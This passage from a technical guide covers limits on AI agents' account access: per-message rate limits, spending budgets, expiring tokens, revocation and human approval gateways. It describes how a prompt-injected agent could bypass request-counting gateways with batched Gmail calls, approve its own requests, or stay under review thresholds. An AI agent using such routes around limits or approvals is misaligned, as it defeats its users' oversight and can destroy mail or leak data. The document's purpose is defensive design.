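Gmail's batchModify operation can change the labels on up to 1,000 messages per request, according to Google's *Method* reference page. Nylas points out that a program can use it to move messages to the trash, because Gmail treats the trash as a label. The published rule therefore allows an agent to trash 3,000 messages in one window and 27,000 over eight hours if no one notices. The agent needs the messages' IDs, and the searches that find them also count toward the limit, so it could reach these totals only if it had collected the IDs earlier.

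Batching could raise the total further. Google lets a program put up to 100 Gmail calls into one web request. Google counts these as 100 calls towards its own limits, but a gateway that counts web requests would count one. If every call were a batchModify, one request could trash 100,000 messages. OneCLI's guide to rules doesn't mention unpacking such requests. If the gateway doesn't unpack them, three requests an hour would be enough to empty almost any mailbox.

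The rule is also too strict for ordinary work. If Maria's agent searches for newsletters and then reads 200 messages one at a time, it needs 201 requests, which would take almost three days at three an hour. Maria would soon raise the limit, perhaps to 300 an hour, and the agent could then trash 300,000 messages an hour with plain batchModify requests.

Cohen also expected the user to be notified when the agent reached the limit. OneCLI's guide to gateway errors describes a response that gives the agent the limit, the window and the number of seconds to wait, but it doesn't mention a message to the user. An agent that follows this response will continue in the next window, and the user may not find out until they look at their inbox.

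The published rule might still have saved most of Yue's mail, mainly because her agent would have used up its three requests on searches. That would be a lucky side effect of blocking nearly everything. Cohen's figure is about right for a different rule that counts each deleted message, combined with a quick response.

### Counting messages by operation

A better rule sets a separate limit for each kind of harm and counts messages instead of requests. For Maria's mail agent, it might look like this:

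```
search and read         2,000 messages an hour
archive                 50 messages a day
move to trash           3 messages an hour, by any route
permanent deletion      never
anything unrecognised   never
```

The gateway has to read each request to apply these limits.

1. It identifies the operation and counts the messages that the request would change. For a batchModify request, this is the length of the list of IDs. For a batch of calls, the gateway adds up the messages in all of them.
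2. If it can't determine the number, it refuses the request.
3. It checks whether the limit has room for that many messages and reserves the room in the same step.
4. It forwards the request. If Google reports that nothing changed, it releases the reservation.

Under this rule, eight hours of unnoticed activity can affect at most 27 of Maria's messages instead of 27,000. The agent can still use bulk requests to work faster, because archiving 50 messages uses the whole daily allowance whether it sends one request or 50. Nylas similarly reserves part of its daily sending quota before it sends a message and releases that part if sending fails.

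OneCLI can't count messages in this way, because its rules only match text and can't measure the length of a list. An administrator can approximate a message limit by blocking the bulk operations and limiting the operation that trashes a single message, so that each request affects only one. The limit has to be an organisation rule, which can't target Maria's mail agent directly but can target a particular connected account. If only that agent uses the connection, the limit in effect applies to the agent alone.

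It is hard to find every route to the same harm. A program can trash a Gmail message by using the trash operation, adding the trash label, or trashing the conversation that contains it. With one request, it can also create a filter that trashes any number of future messages. A limit on only the most obvious route may give a false sense of safety. It is safer to block everything by default and allow a few operations, each with its own limit.

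### Gmail's own quotas

Google limits how fast a program can use Gmail, but an agent can still do damage within the limit. Each operation uses a set number of quota units, and Google allows a program 6,000 units a minute for each user. The table shows what an agent can do with 6,000 units.

| Operation | Units per request | Most requests a minute | Most it can affect in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
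| Read the full text of a message | 60 | 100 | 100 messages |
| Trash one message | 20 | 300 | 300 messages |
| Send a message | 100 | 60 | 30,000 recipients |
| Change labels in bulk, including moving to the trash | 50 | 120 | 120,000 messages |
| Permanently delete in bulk | 50 | 120 | 120,000 messages |

The figure for sending assumes 500 recipients per message, Google's maximum. Gmail's separate daily sending limits would soon stop an agent sending at that rate.

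Reading 1,000 messages in full uses ten minutes of quota, while trashing them uses half a second's worth. The quota measures the load on Google's servers, and destroying a lot of mail may take very little work. Google says the per-user limit is meant to distribute usage fairly among a program's users, but doesn't address how much an agent should be able to do to one person's mailbox.

Google's quota can even make a gateway's limit less effective. Nylas calculates that trashing 1,000 messages one at a time uses 20,000 quota units, more than three times the allowance for a minute, while one bulk request uses 50, so it shows developers how to make bulk requests. A developer who does this to avoid errors from Google also lets an agent do far more with each request the gateway counts.

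Google plans to charge for usage above its request limits, though it had not yet published full billing details when it described the plan. Nylas already charges extra on its paid plan when an organisation sends more than 10,000 messages a month, instead of cutting it off. Charging for the excess suits businesses that don't want their service to stop, but it also lets a hijacked agent continue past the limit and increase the account owner's bill.

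### Budgets that don't refill

The longer an agent's mistakes go unnoticed, the more harm a rate limit allows. A budget caps the total for the whole period and never refills by itself. If Maria's agent can archive 50 messages a day for 30 days, it can archive up to 1,550, because those 30 days may span parts of 31 calendar days. If she adds a budget of 400 for the whole period, it can archive at most 400, even if she never checks.

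The daily limit spreads the damage out, which gives Maria a chance to notice it, and the budget stops it if she doesn't.

A budget can also cover several operations by weighting each one by its potential harm. Archiving a message might use 1 point, trashing one 5, and writing to an unfamiliar address 50. With 200 points, the agent could archive 200 messages or write to four strangers, but not both. If each operation had its own limit instead, a hijacked agent could exhaust every limit, so the worst-case damage would be the sum of what each one allows.

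Someone has to choose the weights, and no method is obviously correct. An email to a stranger may be a harmless question about opening hours, or it may contain Maria's tax return. Weights work best for actions whose harm is fairly predictable. They should not be used for an action that could use up the whole budget in a bad case, because the agent could still take that action once.

Budgets also run out during legitimate work. Maria then has to decide whether the agent has been busy or has gone wrong, and to judge that well, she needs to see what it used the budget for. If she renews the budget every morning without checking, it offers no more protection than a daily rate limit.

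### Payment credentials with built-in caps

Budgets are easiest to apply to payments, because the harm is an amount of money that software can add up. The limit can also be built into the credential, so that it still applies if someone steals the credential and uses it outside the gateway.

In September 2025, Stripe introduced shared payment tokens, which let an agent pay a seller with the user's stored payment method without revealing the card number. Each token works only for a particular seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. Suppose Maria's travel planner receives a token that allows an airline to charge up to $400 before Friday. A hijacker can make the agent buy the wrong ticket from that airline, but can't use the token to pay anyone else or spend more than $400, however long Maria takes to notice.

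This is much stronger than matching text in a gateway, but the cap applies to each token separately. If the planner can obtain ten tokens without asking, Maria could lose $4,000, so she also needs a limit on their total. Restricting the seller helps less when the seller is a large marketplace, because an agent allowed to buy a $400 suitcase there could perhaps buy $400 in gift cards and email the codes to an attacker.

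Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records the user's permission in signed statements called mandates. If Maria is present, she signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. If the agent will buy something later without her, she signs one with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The signature lets a seller or payment company verify what Maria allowed, and it gives her evidence in a dispute. A mandate limits her loss in advance only if the seller or payment company checks the conditions and refuses a payment that breaks them.

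### Budgets shared with sub-agents

Budgets are harder to enforce when an agent delegates work. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a system in which software outside the model tracks what each agent in a chain may reach and how much of its budget it has used. An agent has six ceilings:

- the length of the delegation chain
- cumulative damage
- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
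- combinations of actions across different domains
- computing cost

A sub-agent's ceilings can't be higher than those of the agent that created it.

For cumulative damage, the company that runs the system gives every resource a score between 0 and 1. Muruaga then defines an agent's maximal blast radius as a set of resources:

BR(agent) = resources in its scope ∩ {r : score(r) ≤ ceiling − used}

The set contains everything the agent has permission to reach and whose score fits within what remains of the agent's ceiling. Suppose Maria's travel planner has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.3, which leaves 0.7. If her calendar has a score of 0.1, her mailbox 0.5 and her payment card 0.8, the planner can reach the calendar and the mailbox, but no longer the card.

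Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's set can never contain anything outside its parent's set. The proof has three steps.

1. The sub-agent's scope is the intersection of its parent's scope and the scope of its own role, so it can't include a new resource.
2. Its ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and it inherits at least as much used budget, so it has no more left to spend.
3. Anything the sub-agent can afford with its smaller remainder, the parent can also afford. The sub-agent's set is therefore part of the parent's, and the same argument applies at each further delegation.

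In the example, a sub-agent that checks Maria's calendar might have a ceiling of 0.5. The 0.3 that the planner has used counts against that ceiling, so the sub-agent has 0.2 left, which is enough to reach only the calendar. If it started from zero, it would have the full 0.5, which is enough to reach the mailbox too if the mailbox were in its scope.

The theorem compares a sub-agent with its parent, but it doesn't limit what several sub-agents do together. If the planner has 0.7 left and starts two sub-agents with the same ceiling as its own, each inherits the planner's used total and may also have 0.7 left. The theorem holds for each sub-agent, but if they then keep separate counts, they can use 1.4 between them. All agents must therefore share a single remaining total, and the software must update it atomically, checking and reducing it in one step that no other request can interrupt. Muruaga's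 definition requires an atomic update before each action, but the proof covers only one chain and doesn't address agents that work side by side.

The result also depends on the scores. It guarantees only that delegation won't make the worst case worse, and the worst case may already be unacceptable. If a company scores a mailbox full of contracts at 0.05, an agent can do a lot of harm before it reaches its ceiling.

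Muruaga tested the system on 99 simulated delegation chains of two to eight agents, and all of them produced the expected result. The tests also revealed that the system tracks each session separately, so an attacker who spreads an attack over several sessions starts each one with a clean record. If the budget also resets, an agent can use the full budget in every session, so a user who wants to cap the total needs a limit that carries over between sessions.

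### Budgets that failed

The best evidence on how budgets fail comes from the cost of running agents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which an agent used more of a paid AI model than its owner intended. The cases come from public problem reports about 21 software projects. They involve bills for model usage, not damage to mail or files, but the same counting mistakes could occur in any budget.

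The largest loss one user reported was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a loop in context compaction. Khan also collected 47 related reports, mostly about missing budget features. Of all 110 reports, the largest group was 27 about agents that kept retrying something. The collection shows that overruns recur across many projects, but not how often they happen, because Khan searched for projects with such problems.

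Khan then had five existing tools run an agent that was stuck in a retry loop, with a budget of two cents. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 of their runs. Some of them limited the number of steps instead of the cost. In a related test with a smaller budget, tools of this kind spent up to 1,395% of it, because a limit on steps doesn't control how much each step costs. Counting Gmail requests instead of messages is the same mistake.

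Other tools did track the cost, but checked it only after each call to the model, so one call could always exceed the budget. This hardly matters for a small overrun on a model bill, but it matters more if the call that gets through is a payment or a bulk deletion.

Khan's remedy is to estimate the highest possible cost before a call, reserve that amount, and refund the difference afterwards. The estimate has to be cautious, so by default the software reserves four to six times the actual cost. The method also fails for models that produce hidden reasoning, because the provider charges for text that can't be estimated in advance. Budgets for account actions are easier to enforce, because a gateway can usually count an email's recipients or read a payment's amount before forwarding the request.

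Sub-agents that share a budget can also overspend it even when each one checks the balance first. Suppose two sub-agents share $1 and each wants to spend 80 cents. If both check the balance before either subtracts anything, both find enough money and together they spend $1.60. When Khan reproduced this situation with an ordinary shared counter, the agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it with a lock, which makes each agent wait until the other has finished checking and subtracting.

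Khan's own software, written in Rust, also won't compile a program in which two agents could spend the same money. For a single agent, it kept to the budget no better than a four-line counter in Python. Most people therefore don't need a special tool, but they do need to check the budget before each action and count the spending of every agent that shares it.

### Harm that takes only one request

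A rate limit is most useful when harm grows with the number of requests, as it does when an agent deletes messages one by one or keeps retrying a payment. An agent's mistakes often cause harm this way, but a hijacker may need only the single most valuable request, which a rate limit may still allow.

Suppose an attacker requests a password reset for Maria's bank account and then hijacks her mail agent. The agent can find the reset email, read it and send the link to the attacker in three requests, which even the three-per-hour rule from March would allow. A lower limit wouldn't help much, because the agent has to read mail to do its job and Maria wouldn't notice three unusual requests among hundreds of normal ones.

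Rate limits are especially poor protection against disclosure, because a small amount of data can do a lot of harm. A short API key can open an entire cloud account, and an attacker who obtains a key or password can use it without going through the agent. Revoking the credential stops further use, but there is no similar remedy for a leaked medical record or trade secret.

Some actions are irreversible. An agent can't take back an email after the recipient has read it, and a bank may be unable to recover a transfer. Even if a rate limit allows only one such action a day, the agent could take the most harmful one on the first day.

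Muruaga ran experiments using InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 simulated attacks, and assumed that the model would always obey the attacker. Of the 510 attacks that did direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded, because each required only one action that the agent had permission to take. Muruaga notes that stopping these would require checking the details of each request, such as the recipient or the amount.

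The other 544 attacks tried to steal data. The system stopped all of them by prohibiting certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential data and then sending something to an outsider. This protection depends on the list of prohibited combinations being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of these attacks succeeded. In a separate test on AgentDojo, the full system lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points if a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

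Users can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. If Maria's agent can trash mail but not delete it permanently, she can recover from even a very large mistake as long as she notices within the 30 days that Gmail keeps trashed mail, so the limit on trashing can be fairly generous. She should set the limit on permanent deletion to zero. Even three requests an hour would be too many, since one bulk request can erase 1,000 messages.

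## Access that expires

Even limited to three messages an hour, Maria's mail agent could trash about 1,000 messages during a two-week holiday. If its access works only on weekdays from 9 to 10, it can trash at most 30. Access expires whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, so expiry is especially useful for tokens and agents that their owners have forgotten.

### Four kinds of time limit

"Time-bound access" can mean any of four arrangements.

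| Arrangement | When access ends | What the agent needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | A fixed time after the service issues it | Often just a refresh token, which the program uses without asking anyone |
| Non-renewable lease | A fixed time after the grant | A new request, which goes through the same checks as the first |
| Task-length access | When the task finishes | A new task |
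| Scheduled window | At the end of each planned period, such as 10:00 on weekdays | The start of the next period |

A short token lifetime mainly limits how long an agent can carry on after its access is cancelled. It doesn't by itself limit how long the agent keeps its access, because the agent can keep getting new tokens. *Access Token Lifetime*, a guide for developers who use OAuth, explains that some services issue tokens their servers can verify without a database lookup. The service can't cancel such a token directly, so it gives the token a short life and makes the program request new ones regularly. The service can refuse any of those requests.

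GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on code, creates a token before each job, limits it to one repository and revokes it when the job finishes. The token lasts at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines and 24 hours on a customer's own. For longer jobs, GitHub suggests a personal access token or another method, and that access may well outlast the job.

Granting access only for the length of a task works when the task has a definite end. But an agent that answers mail may never finish, and a hijacked agent can't be relied on to report that it has finished, so the access also needs a maximum duration.

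### One lease from issue to renewal

Suppose a coding agent has to upload files to its company's storage on AWS. A broker that issues short-lived credentials, like the one Hartman proposes, could manage the agent's temporary access as follows.

1. The agent proves its identity and requests 15 minutes of write access to one folder.
2. The broker checks its policy and obtains temporary credentials from AWS. These belong to a role, a set of permissions that several people or programs can take on, and the broker can restrict them to part of what the role allows.
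3. The agent attaches the credentials to its uploads and sends them directly to AWS.
4. After 15 minutes, AWS refuses any further request with those credentials.
5. The broker doesn't extend the lease. The agent must prove its identity again and submit a new request, which the broker checks against the current policy. If an administrator has withdrawn the permission in the meantime, the agent gets nothing.

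The second check helps only if its result can differ from the first. A hijacked agent is still the same program, so it can keep getting new leases as long as its requests fit the policy. Hartman's broker can also compare requests with the agent's usual behaviour and revoke a lease early if something looks wrong.

The lifetimes in the table come from AWS, Google Cloud's *Token types* and GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*.

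| Credential | Lifetime | Can someone end it early? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS credentials for a role | 15 minutes to 12 hours, 1 hour by default | Yes, by blocking the role's existing sessions |
| Google user access token | 1 hour | Yes |
| Google service-account access token | 5 minutes to 12 hours, 1 hour by default | No |
| Google agent identity token | 1 hour by default | No |
| GitHub app's token for a user | 8 hours by default, or no expiry | Yes |

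Administrators set the maximum session length for each AWS role, between 1 and 12 hours. If a program uses one role to take on another, AWS limits the second session to an hour. Other types of temporary AWS credentials can last 36 hours. Google allows service-account tokens to last longer than an hour only if the organisation has changed a setting. A GitHub app that acts as itself instead of for a user gets a token that lasts one hour, according to Microsoft's *Identify supported Access Tokens*.

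None of these tokens can be as short-lived as the 60-second one in Hartman's example. To enforce a one-minute limit, a broker would have to revoke the token before it expires, which Google's service-account tokens don't allow. With those, the broker would have to enforce the limit by keeping the token itself and forwarding the agent's requests.

### Half a lifetime and 2% of the day

If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime, the token has, on average, half its lifetime left. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and four hours for an eight-hour one.

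A mixture of short and long tokens is worse than its average lifetime suggests, because a random moment is more likely to fall within a long token. The thief's average time is then:

average time left = average of L² ÷ (2 × average of L)

Suppose an agent alternates between 15-minute and 12-hour tokens, so the average lifetime is about six hours. A thief who steals the current token at a random time can use it for 5.9 hours on average, nearly twice half the average lifetime, because the agent is usually using a 12-hour token. A few long tokens can undo most of the benefit of many short ones.

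Expiring access helps less if a thief can choose when to steal a token. Malware that stays on the agent's machine can copy each token as it arrives and use it for its full lifetime. Even brief access can be enough to do harm, since an agent can empty most mailboxes within a minute and delete a database in seconds.

Scheduled access is often described by the share of time it is open. Access for 30 minutes a day is open about 2% of the time, and access on weekdays from 9 to 10 is open for 5 of 168 hours a week, or about 3%. A leaked credential tried once at a random moment will probably fail, but a thief who keeps trying has to wait less than a day for the 30-minute window to open.

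The 2% figure is misleading for prompt injection, which reaches an agent while it is working. Suppose an attacker emails Maria at 3:00 a.m. and her agent has access from 9:00 to 9:30. The message does nothing until the agent reads it at 9:00, when its access is active. If the agent reads all of Maria's new mail in that half hour, it reads every malicious message, just as it would if it worked all day.

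The window gives a hijacked agent at most half an hour before its access stops. Maria can also set the window for a time when she is at her desk and likely to notice an attack. But if the malicious text is still in the agent's memory or in an unread message the next morning, the attack can resume at 9:00.

### Refresh tokens and automatic renewal

Storing a refresh token beside a short-lived access token can cancel most of the benefit of expiry, because a thief who copies both has access for much longer than the access token lasts. GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens* describes an access token that expires after eight hours and a refresh token that lasts six months. Each use of the refresh token produces a new pair, so a program that refreshes at least once every six months may never lose access.

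Google's refresh tokens generally work until the user revokes access or another event ends them. Using one also requires the program's own ID and, in some cases, a secret. This requirement is weak protection on a personal computer because installed programs carry the secret in their code, where, as Google acknowledges, it isn't really secret.

Some Google refresh tokens expire. If a developer registers a program for outside users and leaves it in "testing" status, its refresh tokens last seven days, unless it requests only basic profile information. Companies can also require people to sign in again after 1 to 24 hours when a program uses Google's cloud platform, but that setting doesn't cover a program that only reads Gmail.

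Some services replace the refresh token each time a program uses it. According to *Refresh Tokens*, a companion page to the OAuth guide, a second use of the same token suggests that someone has copied it, and the service can then revoke every token connected to it. The service can't detect the copying until both the thief and the real agent have used the token, so if the agent is switched off for a week, the thief may have access for that long.

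A better arrangement would let the user set an end date for the permission itself. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) separates how long the user's permission lasts from how long a program may go without using its refresh token. Suppose Maria grants access for 10 days and the service requires a program to use its refresh token at least every 7 days. If the program uses the token on day 7, its refresh token is good for only 3 more days, because Maria's permission ends on day 10. If it waits until day 8, the token has already expired.

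Services could already offer expiring access, but Watson thinks the risk of sudden interruptions has discouraged them. Under the proposal, the service sends the program both time limits so it can ask the user to renew before access ends. This makes expiry more practical, but users who approve every renewal will still grant indefinite access. An IETF working group had adopted the draft, and the May 2026 version was due to lapse on 9 November.

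Other developers are making renewal less noticeable. Atlassian's *Teamwork Graph CLI changelog* describes a command-line tool that schedules a refresh shortly before a login expires, a feature the setup program turns on automatically. The release also lets the tool refresh a login without a person present, partly so that agents in isolated environments don't lose their refresh tokens. These changes prevent annoying failures, but expiry no longer prompts anyone to check whether the agent still needs access.

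### Temporary access that becomes permanent

People also extend temporary access by never removing it. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an executive at JumpCloud describes a team that gives an agent an existing API key for a trial. The trial becomes part of the business, and the key stays active. The agent may also keep the permissions of an employee who has since changed jobs. The article gives no figures on how often this happens, and JumpCloud has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells identity software. Still, nothing in an ordinary API key prevents it.

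GitHub also lets an app's owner choose tokens that never expire, although it advises against this. It revokes personal access tokens and tokens for ordinary OAuth apps after a year without use. A forgotten agent that checks a repository every night would keep its token under this rule, because each check counts as use.

A required expiry date is safer than a reminder to revoke access later. The software company Speakeasy has added API keys for agents. Each key must have an expiry date, and its permissions can't change after it is issued. If an agent's owner leaves the organisation, the agent stops working until an administrator assigns a new owner. Speakeasy is introducing these keys one organisation at a time.

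### Effects that outlive the access

Ending an agent's access doesn't undo what it has already started. Zhou and Zhang argue that the effect of revoking access depends on how far an operation has progressed, and much the same is true of expiry.

| State of the operation | What ending the access does |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't sent the request | Blocks it |
| The service has accepted a message and will send it later | Nothing, unless the service also cancels the message |
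| The agent sent a request but received no reply | Blocks a retry, but doesn't show whether the first attempt worked |
| The agent has copied data | Blocks further reading, but leaves the copy |
| A recipient has received the data | Nothing |

A missing reply matters most for payments. If Maria's travel planner tries to buy a ticket and its access expires before the airline answers, the purchase may or may not have gone through. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording it as possibly complete until the airline confirms whether it succeeded. Otherwise, the planner could buy a second ticket under a new lease.

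A hijacker can also use brief access to create something that lasts longer, such as a Gmail filter that trashes new mail or a permanent key on a cloud platform. AWS prevents some types of temporary credentials from changing identities and permissions, though one type can if the user has also confirmed their login with a second device. Users should similarly not let any agent with temporary access create filters, keys or other agents.

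### Expiry compared with revocation

Revocation can stop an agent much sooner than expiry, but someone or something has to detect the problem first. For a stolen token, the thief's time is:

time = the smaller of (time left on the token) and (time to notice + revocation delay)

If a thief steals a one-hour token with 40 minutes left and Maria notices after 10, revoking it shortens the thief's access by about 30 minutes. If she notices the next morning, revoking it makes no difference because the token has already expired. With a permanent API key, the thief keeps access until she revokes it.

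The delay before a revoked token stops working varies by service. According to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023), a revoked Google user token typically stops working within a few seconds, but this can vary. Google's tokens for service accounts and agent identities keep working until they expire, even if the owner knows they were stolen. The owner can at least tie an agent identity token to a cryptographic key.

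AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how AWS revokes access by adding a rule to the role that refuses any session that began before a certain moment. AWS sets that moment about 30 seconds in the future, to catch sessions that start while the rule is still spreading through its systems. An agent that takes on the role again after that moment gets a working session, so the revocation may stop it for only about 30 seconds unless the administrator also removes its permission to use the role.

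The rule affects everyone who shares the role, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. AWS therefore recommends blocking the identity behind a session instead, which is possible only if the agent's sessions have their own identity.

Hartman considers some delay in revoking access unavoidable when an agent holds a real token, because services store earlier access decisions and networks fail. The draft recommends very short token lifetimes as the main protection, and a forwarding gateway for services that revoke unreliably. A gateway avoids most of the delay because removing an agent's grant there takes effect at once, even if the service's own token hasn't expired.

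Revocation is also easier when people other than the token's owner can report a leak. GitHub automatically revokes a valid token that someone publishes in a public repository. Anyone who finds a leaked token elsewhere can submit it anonymously, and GitHub will revoke it.

Services sometimes revoke tokens that nobody meant to cancel. GitHub allows at most ten tokens for the same user, app and set of scopes, and revokes the oldest when the app creates another. If someone connects eleven agents through one app, the first could stop working.

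### Agents that other agents depend on

Revoking access is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose Maria's travel planner and work assistant both delegate to a calendar agent, which uses a room-booking agent. Maria withdraws the travel planner's permission to use the calendar agent. If the system also cancels all access further down the chain, her work assistant can no longer use the calendar agent or book rooms. If it cancels nothing further down, agents that depended only on the travel planner may keep their access.

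Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a precise rule. They treat delegations as arrows in a graph that starts from a trusted source, such as the user. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it. For a graph *G* and a withdrawn delegation *e*, the agents that should lose access are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that a path leads to, and the backslash means "except those in". In Maria's case, the work assistant still provides a path to the calendar agent and the room-booking agent, so both keep access.

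When a user withdraws several delegations at once, the system needs to remove all of them before checking what access remains. If Maria withdraws both delegations to the calendar agent and the system checks each one separately, it may find that the other still gives the agent access, and revoke nothing.

The opposite mistake, leaving access in place when it should end, can occur across organisations. If the room-booking agent belongs to another company and its access depends only on the withdrawn delegation, it should lose that access, but a system that can revoke only its own company's agents will not remove it. VERA uses signed records of delegations and revocations so that each company can check, without contacting a central service, whether an agent still has access.

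Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In 13 of the 25, several agents delegated to the same helper, and in 8 the sharing crossed organisations. VERA computed the correct set in all 500 runs. It also preserved access in 320 cases where cancelling the whole chain would have cut off a shared agent that still had another valid path. The tests show that the problem arises in software people use, but they don't measure how often, because the researchers chose the workflows.

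VERA determines who should lose access but relies on other systems to deliver that decision. A company that hasn't received the revocation will keep accepting the agent. The rule also assumes that any one delegation is enough, so it doesn't suit an agent that needs permission from two people. It is the wrong response to a hijacking, too. If an attacker controls the calendar agent, Maria should cut off that agent completely, even though her work assistant depends on it.

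### Time limits in current products

In March 2026, OneCLI said that time-bound access and human approvals were "coming next" for its gateway (Fishner, *NanoClaw Now Uses Agent Vault as Its Default Credential Layer*). It has released approvals, but in early November it still listed time-bound access as "coming soon", and it doesn't appear to have released it since.

The planned feature may also have changed. Fishner described credentials that expire after a period, while the November documentation describes access only during specific time windows. OneCLI's *Get an agent's grants* doesn't mention an end date for grants. Maria could have a separate program add her agent's grant at 9:00 and remove it at 10:00. That program would need a key that can change grants, so she would have to keep the key where the agent can't reach it. If the program failed at 10:00, the agent would keep its access.

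Other vendors do offer time limits, though their documentation shows only what the products are designed to do. Scopebound announced in April that its policy software can restrict agent sessions to certain hours and days of the week (*Changelog*, 2026). The hours are in UTC, so someone in New York who wants a window from 9 to 10 a.m. must set it to 14:00–15:00 in winter and 13:00–14:00 in summer.

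More products offer an end date for access than a schedule. Proton Pass' *agent command* lets users of the password manager create an agent with an expiry date and access to selected vaults. Renewing an agent's access replaces its token, and the old token stops working immediately. But an agent that has already read a password can presumably keep using it after the token expires, so the user may also have to change the password. According to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, an outside company's access to a customer's cloud account also ends after an approved period, and the person who requested it or an administrator can end it sooner.

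HashiCorp's Vault has the shortest limit. In version 2.1 and later of its enterprise edition, an agent sends a signed token from its login provider with every request, and Vault creates its own token that exists only for that request, so a thief has no Vault token to reuse. But the login provider's token lasts longer, and someone who steals it could probably keep making requests until it expires.

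## Human approval of single requests

Rate limits and expiry dates apply to an agent's good and bad requests alike. When a request needs approval, the gateway holds it until a person has looked at it, so that person can allow good requests and refuse bad ones. Under Maria's policy, her mail agent needs her approval for one operation, sending an email. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, a grant gives an agent part of the user's authority in advance, while an approval confirms a particular sensitive operation or extends the grant.

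### How a gateway holds a request

Suppose Maria's agent wants to answer a customer's question about delivery times. With NanoClaw and OneCLI's gateway, the request takes the following path.

1. The gateway finds that the agent needs approval to send mail. It keeps the agent's connection open but doesn't forward the request.
2. NanoClaw looks for an approver. It tries the administrators of the agent's group, then the global administrators, then the owners, and chooses the first person it can reach by direct message. If it can't reach anyone, it refuses the request.
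3. The approver receives a card with the agent's name, a description of the request, and buttons to approve or reject it.
4. If the approver agrees, the gateway adds Maria's token and forwards the request to Google. If not, the request fails.
5. If nobody answers, the gateway refuses the request. OneCLI sets the limit at five minutes. The card stays in the chat with a note that it timed out, so Maria can see later what she missed.

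Because a request is refused if Maria doesn't respond, a hijacked agent gains nothing by waiting until she is asleep. But this also stops her agent from answering customers at night, which may tempt her to remove the approval requirement.

If the gateway supplies a summary, the card has labelled fields that describe what the request does. Otherwise it shows only the type of request and the web address, without any search terms. Gmail uses the same address for every message a program sends, so Maria would learn that her agent is trying to send a message, but not what it says or who it is for. OneCLI's own console also shows a preview of the request's contents, but Gmail's interface accepts messages in an encoded form, so Maria could read the preview only if the console decoded it.

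### Three levels of approval

Hartman's CB4A draft sorts requests into three levels, so that people don't have to decide all of them.

| Level | Requests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorised in advance and typical of the agent | Software, in less than 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | Moderately risky or unusual for the agent | A person who gets a notification, with refusal after five minutes by default |
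| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person who also confirms with a security key or passkey |

The third level doesn't accept codes from a text message or an app, because attackers can trick people into revealing them. If the approval service fails, first-level requests continue and the gateway refuses the rest.

In a company, Hartman would send each request to the agent's owner or the team responsible for it, because they know what the agent normally does. Billing requests could go to the finance department. If the approver doesn't respond, the request can pass to a manager or a backup. This lets work continue, but the backup may know little about the agent. At home, every request goes to the same person.

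A hijacked agent can try to avoid human approval by making requests that qualify for the first level. For example, it could read confidential messages one at a time if reading is part of its normal work. Hartman suggests looking for suspicious patterns across requests and agents, but a person might never review an attack made up of ordinary requests.

### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

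Requiring approval doesn't limit an agent that can approve its own requests. If the gateway emailed Maria a confirmation link, an agent with access to her inbox might be able to follow it. An agent working in her browser could click "approve" on a page where she was already signed in, and one with access to her chat account could answer NanoClaw's card.

NanoClaw's command-line tool can list pending requests but can't approve them. OneCLI also lets programs submit decisions, so Maria must keep the key for that interface away from her agents. Hartman warns that an outside attacker could take over the approver's messaging channel or intercept the reply, and recommends cryptographically signed decisions.

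The approval must also cover exactly what the agent will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research on coding agents in which the action a user approved could differ from the one the software carried out. A gateway that holds the original request and forwards it after approval largely avoids this. The risk is greater when an agent asks for permission first and sends the request afterwards. Maria might approve an email to Anna, and the agent might then address it to someone else.

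### SUDP: a signature for one operation

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which addresses both problems. A custodian, which can be a gateway, stores the user's credentials in encrypted form. The user approves requests on a device the agent can't control, such as a phone. For Maria's email, the protocol would work as follows.

1. The agent writes an ordinary request to Gmail, with a reference to Maria's credential in place of the credential itself.
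2. The custodian turns the request into a standard description. This includes the operation, the details that matter (such as the recipient), an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may carry it out. The custodian also creates a random number that works only once and expires within minutes.
3. Maria's phone displays the description.
4. If she agrees, she confirms with her passkey, which signs a value calculated from the description and the random number.
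5. The custodian marks the random number as used, recalculates the value from the description it received, and checks the signature.
6. If everything matches, the custodian decrypts the credential, sends the request to Gmail and gives the agent only the result.

The value that Maria signs is:

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here o is the description, r is the random number, H is a hash function and ‖ joins pieces of data. The label is fixed text that keeps the signature from being valid for some other purpose. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after Maria has approved, H(o) changes, so β changes and her signature no longer matches. If the agent submits the same approval again, the custodian finds that r has already been used.

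Maria's passkey also produces a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the credential, so someone who steals the custodian's database can't use the credentials in it. This is stronger protection than OneCLI's open-source version provides.

Maria can avoid approving every request separately by signing a standing approval for something low-risk, such as reading her inbox, or by approving a list of operations with one signature. With a standing approval, the custodian presumably has to keep her decryption key until the approval expires, which makes the stored credentials easier to steal.

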